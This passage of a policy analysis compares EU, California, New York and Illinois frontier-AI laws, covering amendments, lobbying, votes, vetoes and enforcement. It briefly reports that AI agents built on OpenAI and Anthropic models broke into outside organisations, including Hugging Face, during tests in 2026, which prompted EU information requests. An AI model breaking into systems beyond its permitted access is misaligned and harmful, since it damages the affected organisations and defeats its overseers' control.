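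Four months later it proposed a delay after all, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but only for the high-risk rules. The new start date would have depended on when technical standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for most systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over models.

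Parliament and the Council had expected to agree in late April 2026. They missed that date because they disagreed about AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal in May, Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and the Council did so on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

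The amendment weakening the Act took eight months, compared with three years for the Act itself, even though it required the same approvals. The veto-player model can explain this speed by what would have happened without an agreement. In August 2026, companies would have had to meet detailed requirements without the standards meant to explain them and, in some countries, without a working supervisor. Even a legislator who liked the rules could prefer a delay to that. The deadline therefore helped those who wanted to postpone the law, as the December 2023 deadline had helped those who wanted to pass it.

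### What the amendment changed

The 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, makes 43 numbered changes to the AI Act. The largest delay the rules for high-risk AI. Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed a start date that depended on progress on the standards. Legislators set fixed dates instead, so companies would not gain more time if that work was slow.

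Other changes loosen the Act. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, only to take measures that support that understanding. Medium-sized firms get some of the concessions that small ones already had. Most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, although the Commission has to write equivalent ones into the machinery law.

Legislators also tightened some rules. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such content. The AI Office gains sole authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it can inspect those companies' premises in the EU.

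Only one of the 43 changes is in the chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. It can only assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. This slightly helps companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, because the Commission has lost one way of giving the code force beyond its signatories. The computation threshold, the duties to evaluate models and report incidents, and the maximum fine have not changed since 2024.

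| | High-risk rules | General-purpose model rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original start | August 2026, or August 2027 for regulated products | August 2025 |
| Practical guidance | Technical standards, still late in 2026 | Code of practice, finished in July 2025 |
| Main supervisors | National authorities, some not yet in place | AI Office |
| Who bears the cost | Many companies in many industries | A small number of developers, the largest of them American |
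| Result of the amendment | Delayed by 12 to 16 months | Duties unchanged |

### Policy feedback

The political scientist Paul Pierson developed the theory of policy feedback in the 1990s. He argued that a policy changes the politics of later decisions about it, because some people receive benefits they will defend, officials get jobs that depend on it, and companies and households make investments they would lose if it ended.

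Pierson studied Margaret Thatcher's and Ronald Reagan's attempts to cut the British and American welfare states, and found that most large programmes survived. One especially relevant exception is Britain's earnings-related state pension, which Thatcher's government cut in 1986. It was easier to cut than a mature programme because it had begun only in 1978 and had few recipients to defend it.

For the AI Act, the theory implies that rules already in force should survive better than rules that have not yet taken effect. By contrast, Pepper Culpepper, another American political scientist, argues that organised firms do best after a law has passed, when the press and voters have moved on and the remaining questions are technical. He calls this "quiet politics". On his account, businesses should have gained most from the code of practice, a long technical document that few voters had heard of.

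Policy feedback fits the comparison in the table better. When Parliament and the Council voted in June 2026, the model duties had applied for ten months. The AI Office had staff to supervise them, and most of the largest developers had signed the code of practice and joined a taskforce, chaired by the office, on how to apply it. Fewer people had a stake in the high-risk rules starting on time. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, which wrote the proposal, and the final amendment gave the office more authority. The theory would predict this of an institution created by a law.

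Readiness may be a simpler explanation. The amendment's stated reasons for the delay are late standards and missing national authorities, and neither problem applied to the model rules. But the two explanations overlap. The model rules were ready partly because the Act had created an office responsible for getting the code written. The high-risk rules depended on private standards organisations, which the Commission can ask to hurry but does not run.

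A third possibility is that the firms with the most influence over European governments got what they wanted. Manufacturers and banks in every member state faced the high-risk rules, whereas the model rules fell mainly on American companies. This is a serious rival explanation because it doesn't depend on feedback. The main evidence against it is that Mistral, which had strong support from the French government in 2023, asked for a delay to the model duties in 2025 and didn't get one. But Mistral is only one company, and since it signed the code, it may not have pressed hard for the delay.

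The advocacy coalition framework also passes this test, but only because it treats delays as secondary and so fits a delay to either set of rules. Only policy feedback gives a reason to expect legislators to postpone the high-risk rules but not the model rules. However, a researcher who already knew the result could easily have picked the features of the two sets of rules that make the theory look right. The investments that Pierson's theory stresses are also hard to observe here, because companies don't publish what they spend on complying with the model rules.

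In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident cannot have protected the model rules, because it came after both votes.

### Enforcement since August 2026

A rule can stay in the statute and still have no effect if nobody enforces it. The AI Office could not enforce the model duties before August 2026, and some companies behaved accordingly. In March an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of their training data, while smaller ones had been more forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

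On 2 August the office gained the power to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and impose the Act's fines (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded reporters in September (Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)). For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027.

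The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler describes the office's approach before then as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His law firm represents model developers in the EU and is part of a small industry that now earns money from the Act.

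OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies and could open formal cases that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The office had used its mildest power within three weeks of getting it, but had not yet fined a model developer.

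Defenders of the rules are trying to make sure that it does. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that, before enforcement began, researchers and civil society organisations wrote to the Commission urging it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained of Europe's silence after the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Office has also opened a channel through which companies that build on other firms' models can report those firms for breaking the rules. If companies use it, the Act will gain defenders with a commercial interest in its enforcement, which would be much stronger evidence of policy feedback than anything available in June.

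There are also reasons to expect weak enforcement. The AI Office told Soares that it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but hiring them depends on the 2027 budget. President Trump has threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies, and the first large fine under the AI Act would probably fall on an American company.

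The first cases may also fail because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents, but the Commission can reply that the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks includes risks from a model's development. If the lawyers are right, developers may have no obligations under the Act for what a model does before its release, and changing that would require another amendment.

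## California's SB 1047: passed by the legislature and vetoed in 2024

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, two months after the political deal on the EU AI Act. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

### What the bill required

SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes. It defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

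Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check the identity of customers who rented enough to train such a model.

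The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, traces the computation threshold to President Biden's executive order. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computation, so the bill would not have applied to any existing model at first.

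The wording changed a great deal between June and September, as the committee's analysis and the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show.

| | Draft of 5 June | Draft of 20 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Developers could certify before training that a model would have no hazardous abilities | None | None |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
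| Outside audits | Optional | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory from 2026 |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | No division, a nine-member board, and enforcement by the Attorney General |
| Yearly certification | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | A statement, with no new criminal liability |

The June changes mostly made the bill stricter. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that a developer could not certify a model as harmless before training it, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. The committee agreed and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have had to meet all of the bill's requirements. It also limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controls, which answered a complaint from open-source developers.

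### What Wiener cut in August, and who had asked for it

The largest cuts came on 15 August, in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had written to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made the changes it listed. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists Wiener's changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Comparing the two lists shows how far the amendments met Anthropic's requests.

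| Anthropic's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, but a board and some rule-making powers remained |
| Remove references to perjury | Granted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of models and computing power | Granted |
| Exempt anyone who spends less than about $10 million adapting a covered model | Granted |
| Make the quality of a company's protocol a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Granted |
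| Largely confine enforcement before any harm to dishonesty, missing protocols and imminent catastrophe | Partly granted: civil penalties only after harm or with an imminent risk |
| Leave the content of the protocol to the company | Mostly refused |
| Drop the identity checks on computing customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Refused |

Other groups besides Anthropic sought changes to the bill. Trade associations had also objected to the perjury clause, and Calvin attributes the removal of the pricing rules to complaints from start-ups and larger companies. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* overstates the change by crediting Anthropic with removing the threat of legal action by the Attorney General, who could still sue.

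Legislators also brought the audits forward by two years, which Anthropic had not requested in its letter. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company wrote the August version. Overall, the changes still weakened the bill, since the final text had no dedicated regulator and much narrower penalties.

### Votes and lobbying

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which reproduces the legislative record, gives these votes.

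| Date in 2024 | Body | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
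| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

Opposition grew after Wiener had weakened the bill, so the strictness of the text can't explain the trend. The lobbying campaign is a more likely explanation. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis listed 41 organisations in support and nine against. The Assembly committee's June analysis listed 39 in support and 19 against, leaving aside four with conditional positions. By the end of August, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate tally, and more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*.

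The count measures how many people each side could mobilise, but it is a poor measure of how strongly they felt or how much they mattered. For example, the June opponents included an association of road-barricade rental companies, which was unlikely to train a frontier model.

The campaign against SB 1047 did not stop it in the legislature. By contrast, that summer Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly privacy committee, withdrew a bill against discrimination by AI after the Senate had drastically cut it, and Josh Lowenthal shelved a bill to fine social media companies for harming children. Industry usually won such cuts in appropriations committees. SB 1047 lost its proposed regulator in one of these committees but kept most of the duties it placed on developers.

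### Supporters and opponents

SB 1047 had three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that propose or champion a bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is linked to the organisation behind a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice is a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action campaigns against concentrated economic power. Most of the other registered supporters were AI safety groups and small technology firms, though California's largest service workers' union had joined by June.

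Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. They argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models. OpenAI added that weapons and national security were federal matters, a point CalChamber (2024) had made in April. Anthropic told Newsom in August that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, but Fortune (2024) reported that the company still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting requirements.

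Researchers were split over the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of deep learning who shared the Turing Award, supported it. Bengio said that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University argued that the shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on open models, because a developer might switch a model off. Li was reportedly developing an AI start-up.

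Democrats were split too, mostly between state legislators and members of Congress. Nearly all the votes for the bill came from Democrats in the state legislature, though some Republicans, such as Assemblymember Devon Mathis, also supported it. Its critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support legal requirements and wanted legislators to deal with demonstrated harms, such as misinformation and discrimination. Wiener and Pelosi both represented San Francisco, so neither party nor constituency explains why they disagreed.

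Calvin, quoted by Senator Scott Wiener's office, said that the vast majority of Californians backed the bill, and Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute said polls showed broad support for regulating AI safety. Neither gave a figure, and both worked for organisations campaigning for the bill. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) describes Californians as both worried and cautiously optimistic about AI. This is not strong evidence that voters would have punished a governor for signing or vetoing the bill.

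### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main objections. The first was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

The facts partly support this. The Assembly committee's staff had written that models above the threshold might be harmless, while smaller ones might one day be dangerous. The final bill required a state agency to update the computation threshold every year from 2027. But lowering the $100 million cost threshold would have required a new law, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less.

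The objection is still a weak reason for a veto. If small models are also dangerous, the remedy is to cover them too, whereas a veto leaves both large and small models uncovered. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also uses training computation to decide which models it covers. This suggests that the objection wasn't decisive, although he may have minded that criterion less in a law with lighter duties.

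Newsom's second objection was that SB 1047 ignored how people would use a model. He said it took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". The bill did ignore use. Whether that is a fault depends on the harm. The setting matters a great deal for software that screens job applicants, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whoever uses it and whatever its official use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the veto, argued that once a company has developed a system unsafely, nobody can enforce restrictions on what its users do with it. The reference to basic functions is misleading, because the bill's duties concerned catastrophic harm, not everyday tasks.

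The third objection, and the most defensible, was that California should base its rules on evidence, including an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. In July Anthropic, which believed the risks were real, had warned that the state might write bad practices into law because safety research was new. But the August amendments had already partly addressed this concern by replacing "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care, a familiar standard in American law. The Senate Judiciary Committee had noted that Californians were already liable for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Kohler and Klaus conclude that the amended bill would mostly have clarified an existing duty, though it would also have let the state act against a company that refused to test its models.

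Newsom also rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. On the day of the veto, he also announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). This effort became the working group that prepared a framework for regulating frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

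### Was a policy window open?

The multiple streams framework expects a bill to reach a vote after a problem threatens the government's re-election, the government changes, or the national mood swings. None of these clearly happened in California in the year before August 2024. Newsom had been governor since 2019, no AI disaster had occurred, and the bill dealt with models that nobody had yet built. ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 had drawn attention to AI more than a year earlier, but the policy windows that Kingdon described are too brief to have stayed open that long.

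The framework explains the policy stream better. Companies had already promised, to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, to test their models and publish safety frameworks. The bill would have turned many of those promises into law, so its main duties were proposals that specialists already considered workable.

The drafts also fit Øvald's view that bargaining mostly trims a finished proposal. The protocol, the shutdown capability and the threshold of 10^26 operations stayed in the bill from June to the final text, while the negotiators cut back enforcement. The EU's negotiators started with a less complete proposal and wrote much of their law during the trilogues.

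Getting an issue onto the agenda is a separate step from getting a law adopted. Wiener had put the issue on the agenda and won majorities in both chambers, but the bill also needed the governor's consent to become law. Newsom's veto blocked the bill but did not close the policy window, because the subject stayed on the agenda, as his promise of further work showed.

Punctuated equilibrium theory explains the opponents' next move better. After failing to stop the bill in the legislature, they concentrated on the governor. Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said before the veto that Newsom regarded the industry as a "crown jewel of California's economy". This image of AI as a source of growth probably helped the opponents more with the governor than with the legislature.

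### Who would have paid

SB 1047 fits Wilson's category of entrepreneurial politics because its compliance costs would have fallen on the few developers able to spend over $100 million on a training run. Such bills usually need a scandal to pass. SB 1047 passed both chambers without one, which is evidence against Wilson's typology, but the governor's veto is consistent with it.

The scheme also fits the opposition poorly. If only a few companies would have borne the costs, it does not explain why so many small firms, investors and trade associations fought the bill. Some may have misread it, expected costs to reach them through the models they used, or feared that a later legislature would lower the threshold. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that the bill would favour the largest companies, and quoted another group that called it an attempt at regulatory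 capture by companies with closed models. But Google and OpenAI, which both sold closed models, opposed the bill. Stigler's prediction that an industry will seek barriers to entry therefore does not hold here, unless the leading companies misjudged their own interests.

The veto fits the simpler claim that the largest developers got what they wanted, but the legislature's votes for the bill do not. If the industry had that much power over the state, it should have been able to stop the bill in committee, as it seems to have done with the bill on social media. Perhaps its influence was greatest with the governor, who answers for the whole state's economy. He opens his veto message by praising California as home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

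### Coalitions or a temporary alliance?

The supporters looked something like an advocacy coalition. Of the 41 organisations listed as supporters in April, 36 were still listed in June, and at least one of the other five, the Future of Life Institute, continued to back the bill. Most believed that frontier models could cause a catastrophe and that their developers should have legal duties. In August they gave up the proposed regulator and the perjury clause but kept the duties, as the advocacy coalition framework would predict.

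Even so, they did not all want the bill for the same reason. Economic Security California Action had stressed that three companies controlled the computing power and large models that start-ups need, and the pricing rules were meant to address this. The bill lost those rules in August, but the group kept supporting it and condemned the veto. Its representative still had reason to support the bill, which provided for a public computing cluster, though only if the legislature later funded it.

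The bill's opponents had little in common beyond opposing it. The Chamber of Progress dismissed the dangers as science fiction. OpenAI wanted federal rules, Lofgren wanted laws on present harms, and open-source developers feared liability for what others did with their models. These are different policy core beliefs, and some of them would support rival bills, so the opposition was a temporary alliance. Anthropic belonged to neither side, since it accepted the supporters' view of the risk and much of the opponents' view of enforcement.

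One legislative session is also far too short to show whether either group would last a decade, the period used in Sabatier's framework. Checking whether the same organisations took the same sides on the next bills would be a stronger test.

### Does the veto-player model explain the result?

The veto-player model identifies who could stop the bill and explains why large majorities were not enough. Overriding a veto takes 27 votes in California's Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill passed with 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly. Six of the 15 Assembly members who had not voted could have supplied the missing votes, but the legislature never voted on an override.

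Beyond that, the model mostly redescribes the veto unless there is independent evidence of what Newsom wanted. Kohler wrote on 11 September that the governor had taken no position. Kovacevich's description of him before the veto was consistent with that outcome, but Kovacevich was a lobbyist who wanted it. Other governors were more open about their views. Connecticut's Ned Lamont had effectively killed an AI bill that year by threatening to veto it, and Colorado's Jared Polis had signed one reluctantly.

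In the worked example of a veto, the legislature knew the governor's preferences, but Newsom had not stated his. Wiener may have thought the August cuts were enough, or he may have judged that a veto would do him little harm because he could try again. Letters between the two offices, or notes of their meetings, could show which explanation is right.

The model also places bills on a single scale from weak to strict, which does not match Newsom's objections. He wrote that he wanted enforceable consequences for bad actors, and he objected to how the bill chose which AI models to cover. If he meant what he wrote, a weaker bill that chose models the same way might not have satisfied him.

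### Persuaded by industry or already convinced?

Newsom's second objection closely resembles the trade associations' complaint that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". The resemblance is weak evidence of industry influence, a "straw in the wind" in process-tracing terms. He could have heard the argument from companies, Pelosi, Lofgren or Li, or believed it before anyone lobbied him. His rejection of the argument that Congress should handle the matter doesn't show that he was independent of the industry either, because few governors willingly give up their state's powers.

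Better evidence would come from before February 2024. Newsom issued an executive order on AI in September 2023. If his speeches or his staff's notes on that order show that he already wanted the state to regulate uses and not models, he did not get that view from lobbying over SB 1047. If they show that he favoured rules for the largest models, he later changed his mind, and the next step would be to find out when.

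A staff memo from the summer of 2024 that recommended signing, followed by calls from company executives and then a reversal, would be nearly conclusive evidence of persuasion. An early draft of the veto message that shared wording with a company's private letter, but not with its public statements, would also be strong evidence.

Newsom wrote that he had signed over a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days. If the same companies had opposed several of those as hard as they opposed SB 1047, it is less likely that he simply did as they asked. If he signed only bills they accepted, that would be consistent with the companies having persuaded him, but equally with his having agreed with them from the start.

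Some influence would not appear in any of these records. A governor whose state depends on the industry's taxes may avoid offending the industry even if no lobbyist calls, and may sincerely regard that as good policy. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare Newsom with governors who faced a similar bill but had no large AI companies in their state.

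## The state laws that passed: California, New York and Illinois

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another frontier AI safety bill by Scott Wiener. The two bills make an unusually close comparison because the state, the author and the governor were the same. His signature shows that he wasn't opposed to all regulation of frontier models. But the comparison can't isolate why he signed the second bill, because the text, the expert advice, the lobbying and the federal government had all changed.

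The governors of New York and Illinois signed similar laws within the next ten months, so a second question is whether the states copied one another.

### What Wiener gave up

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
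| Ability to shut a model down | Compulsory | Not required |
| Outside audits | Compulsory from 2026 | None |
| Identity checks on computing customers | Compulsory | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New regulator | A nine-member board | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

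For a model with $100 million of computing costs, the maximum first penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes companies' own promises enforceable. Its full set of duties applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect their models from theft. The Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about it. The state sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company could write an undemanding one and easily comply with it.

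The definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury.

### The governor's experts

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. One of its three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had criticised the bill. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported it, reviewed a draft of the group's report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025, recommended public information about risks and safeguards, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation, an approach it called "trust but verify". The group did not endorse any particular bill.

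The order of events fits the view that the report shaped SB 53. When the state Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May, it dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, both left over from SB 1047. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported at the time. The May vote therefore doesn't show how much support frontier safety rules had.

But the ideas predated the report. Safety frameworks had been in SB 1047 and in the companies' voluntary promises, and New York's legislature passed a bill containing them in June 2025 without a working group of its own. The Carnegie Endowment also attributes the shift toward transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047. The report's main contribution was probably to give the ideas authority, since Newsom had objected that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis and his own appointees had now supplied one. His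 other two objections also apply to SB 53, which selects models by size and ignores how people use them.

Legislators did not follow the working group on everything. In July the Assembly's privacy committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030, citing the group's support for independent assessment (Bennett 2025, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*). The legislature removed the requirement in September. SB 53 also uses a revenue threshold, although the working group had warned against thresholds based on company size because small firms such as DeepSeek can build powerful models.

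### Who supported and opposed SB 53

The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists the late cuts, which it says were meant to address opponents' concerns. Besides dropping the audits, legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer. Developers would also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally, instead of having to publish the assessments.

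Anthropic supported SB 53, telling the committee that without such a law, developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to compete. The bill meets three of Anthropic's requests that Wiener had refused or mostly refused in 2024, on the content of safety protocols, identity checks and the deadline for incident reports. This is fairly good evidence that the bill took Anthropic's position, but not that the company's lobbying was the reason, because other opponents of SB 1047 had also wanted lighter rules.

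The trade associations got less. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet asked for 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, and objected to sending the state summaries every three months. They also wanted the bill to cover risky models regardless of the developer's size. The legislature rejected all of this. The last request is close to what Stigler would expect of established companies, since it would have extended the burden to their smaller rivals. It may also have been a tactic, since the same associations had fought a bill with no revenue threshold the year before.

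SB 53 faced much less opposition than SB 1047 had in 2024. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) listed 48 organisations in favour and eight against, whereas more than 150 organisations and individuals eventually opposed SB 1047. None of the eight was a frontier developer. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Both majorities exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, while SB 1047 had fallen six votes short of that in the Assembly.

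Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, and the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce criticized both bills. The advocacy coalition framework would predict this stability, although two sessions are a small sample. The framework is worse at explaining the bills' content. It predicts that allies will keep their central demand, but Wiener and the sponsors dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, the most important duty in SB 1047, and kept only the more general principle that developers should have legal duties.

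In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, then dropped it. Newsom had mentioned in his veto message that California might act alone if Congress did not, so federal inaction made it easier for him to sign SB 53. The threat of preemption seems to have influenced the bill's text, which lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own.

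Newsom's signature fits the veto-player model, which implies that a legislature should send a governor a weaker bill after a veto. A researcher could have predicted the signature in mid-September 2025 from the cuts to the bill and the working group's report. It is much harder to tell which changes were necessary. Newsom might have signed the July version, which included audits from 2030, but the legislature never sent it to him.

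### New York's rewritten law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. This version was closer to SB 1047 than to the later SB 53. It would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks, and its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered some cheaper models trained on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation.

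Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the New York bill on 19 December, eight days after Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. She signed on condition that the legislature would amend it. New York governors often use this procedure, called a chapter amendment, to change a bill without vetoing it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

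The amendment replaced the entire main article with a text close to California's. It removed the ban on releasing risky models, adopted California's revenue threshold, and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The Senate approved it 58–1 in January 2026, Hochul signed it on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York kept or added some stricter rules. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. An office in the Department of Financial Services can make further rules and charge developers for its costs. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file a disclosure statement with the office. But the final law has no whistleblower protections, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

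The veto-player model explains the New York negotiations well if it accounts for procedure. Newsom could only accept or reject SB 1047 as it stood, so agreement in California took a second bill and another year. Hochul could negotiate changes after the legislature had voted, and legislators who had passed a strict bill accepted a weak one rather than risk a veto. She could also draw on the text of SB 53, which Newsom, a fellow Democrat, had signed less than three months before.

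Meanwhile, the industry was campaigning against Bores. Several AI companies and investors had set up super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to help candidates they favoured. The largest, Leading the Future, had funding from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 it named Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target. The campaign can't explain why the legislature passed RAISE, because the vote took place five months earlier. It could have strengthened Hochul's position in December, but that effect would be hard to separate from her own reservations. If the donors also wanted to deter legislators in other states, they failed in Illinois.

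### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. He and the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, are both Democrats. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as the third law to use the same core template. The act also reserves AI regulation to the state, so cities cannot write their own rules.

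The main addition in Illinois is a yearly audit, which large developers must pay an independent third party to carry out from 1 January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the framework it wrote for itself, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass.

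Audit requirements had been in SB 1047, the July draft of SB 53 and an early version of RAISE, but dropped out each time. Capture theory explains those removals well, because audits are among the more expensive duties for companies. It doesn't explain why the audit requirement survived in Illinois.

Pritzker may have been more willing than Newsom to sign a strict bill because the largest developers have their headquarters outside Illinois, which gave him less reason to protect a local industry. But they are not based in New York either, and Hochul still cut her state's bill down. With only three governors to compare, the evidence for this explanation is weak.

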